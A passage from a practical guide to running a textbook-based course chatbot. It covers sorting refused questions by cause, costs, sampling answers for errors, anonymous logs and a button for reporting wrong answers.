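### Reviewing refusals and extending the text

An operator can use refused questions to find gaps in the text, but needs to sort them first because a refusal can have several causes. The last row of this table comes from Trinity, where students used a visual-effects program called Nuke. The other rows are invented.

| Blocked or refused question | What the record shows | What to do |
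|---|---|---|
| "When is the midterm?" | No stored file gives the date | Add the course calendar |
| "Why do companies keep money in the bank?" | The search missed page 212 | Repair the search |
| "What does the diagram on page 214 mean?" | The program stored the page without its diagram | Add the picture or a description |
| "How much cash should a firm hold?", from 14 students | The book gives no amount | Ask the lecturer to write a note, or keep the refusal |
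| "How do I install Nuke?" | A safety filter mistook the name for a weapon | Adjust the filter |

Only the first and fourth questions call for new text. A teacher needs to judge the fourth, since the course may leave the amount open on purpose. If 14 students ask anyway, a paragraph explaining why there is no single right amount could help all of them. The operator should rerun the test questions after each addition.

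At Trinity, the course text needed two to four updates a week, and each took staff about an hour. Running the assistant for seven weeks cost about 841 euros, of which only about 6 went to the language model and embeddings. Most of the rest paid for rented servers that were larger than necessary.

The list of refusals doesn't include questions that the chatbot answered but should have refused. To find those, someone has to check a random sample of its answers against the book. Alan received roughly 185 questions a week, so checking 20 would cover about a tenth. Teachers can also learn where students are struggling by reading the chat logs, as four of the 25 instructors interviewed in the trial at 19 universities said they did.

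Anonymous logs make some students more willing to ask questions. One student at Trinity found the assistant most helpful for "dumb questions". But anonymity prevents a teacher from following up with a student who is lost. As a compromise, the operator can give each student a random code and count how many students ask about a topic without knowing who they are. Students should know before they start what the system records and who can read it.

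### Letting one student's check protect the class

Alan lets students rate each answer, which helps show whether they find it useful. Ratings are a poor way to find errors, though, because people rate wrong answers almost as highly as right ones. A separate button for reporting a problem should offer a few reasons, such as "the passage doesn't support this" or "the book does answer my question", and automatically save the question, the answer and the passages so that the student doesn't have to describe them.

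A button for reporting errors makes occasional checking far more valuable. Suppose 20 students receive the same wrong answer, each has a 12 per cent chance of opening the source, and half of those who open it notice the error and report it. Each student has only a 6 per cent chance of reporting it, but if they act independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71 per cent. Without a way to report the error, the few who noticed it would avoid the mistake themselves, and the rest would go into the exam believing the wrong answer.

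A report helps the other 19 only if somebody reads it in time. Use peaks just before exams, so the person responsible should check the reports daily then, because a weekly review would come too late. Correcting the chatbot doesn't reach students who have already read the wrong answer, and the teacher can't write to them individually if the logs are anonymous. The teacher can reach everyone by posting a short correction on the course page that quotes the right passage.
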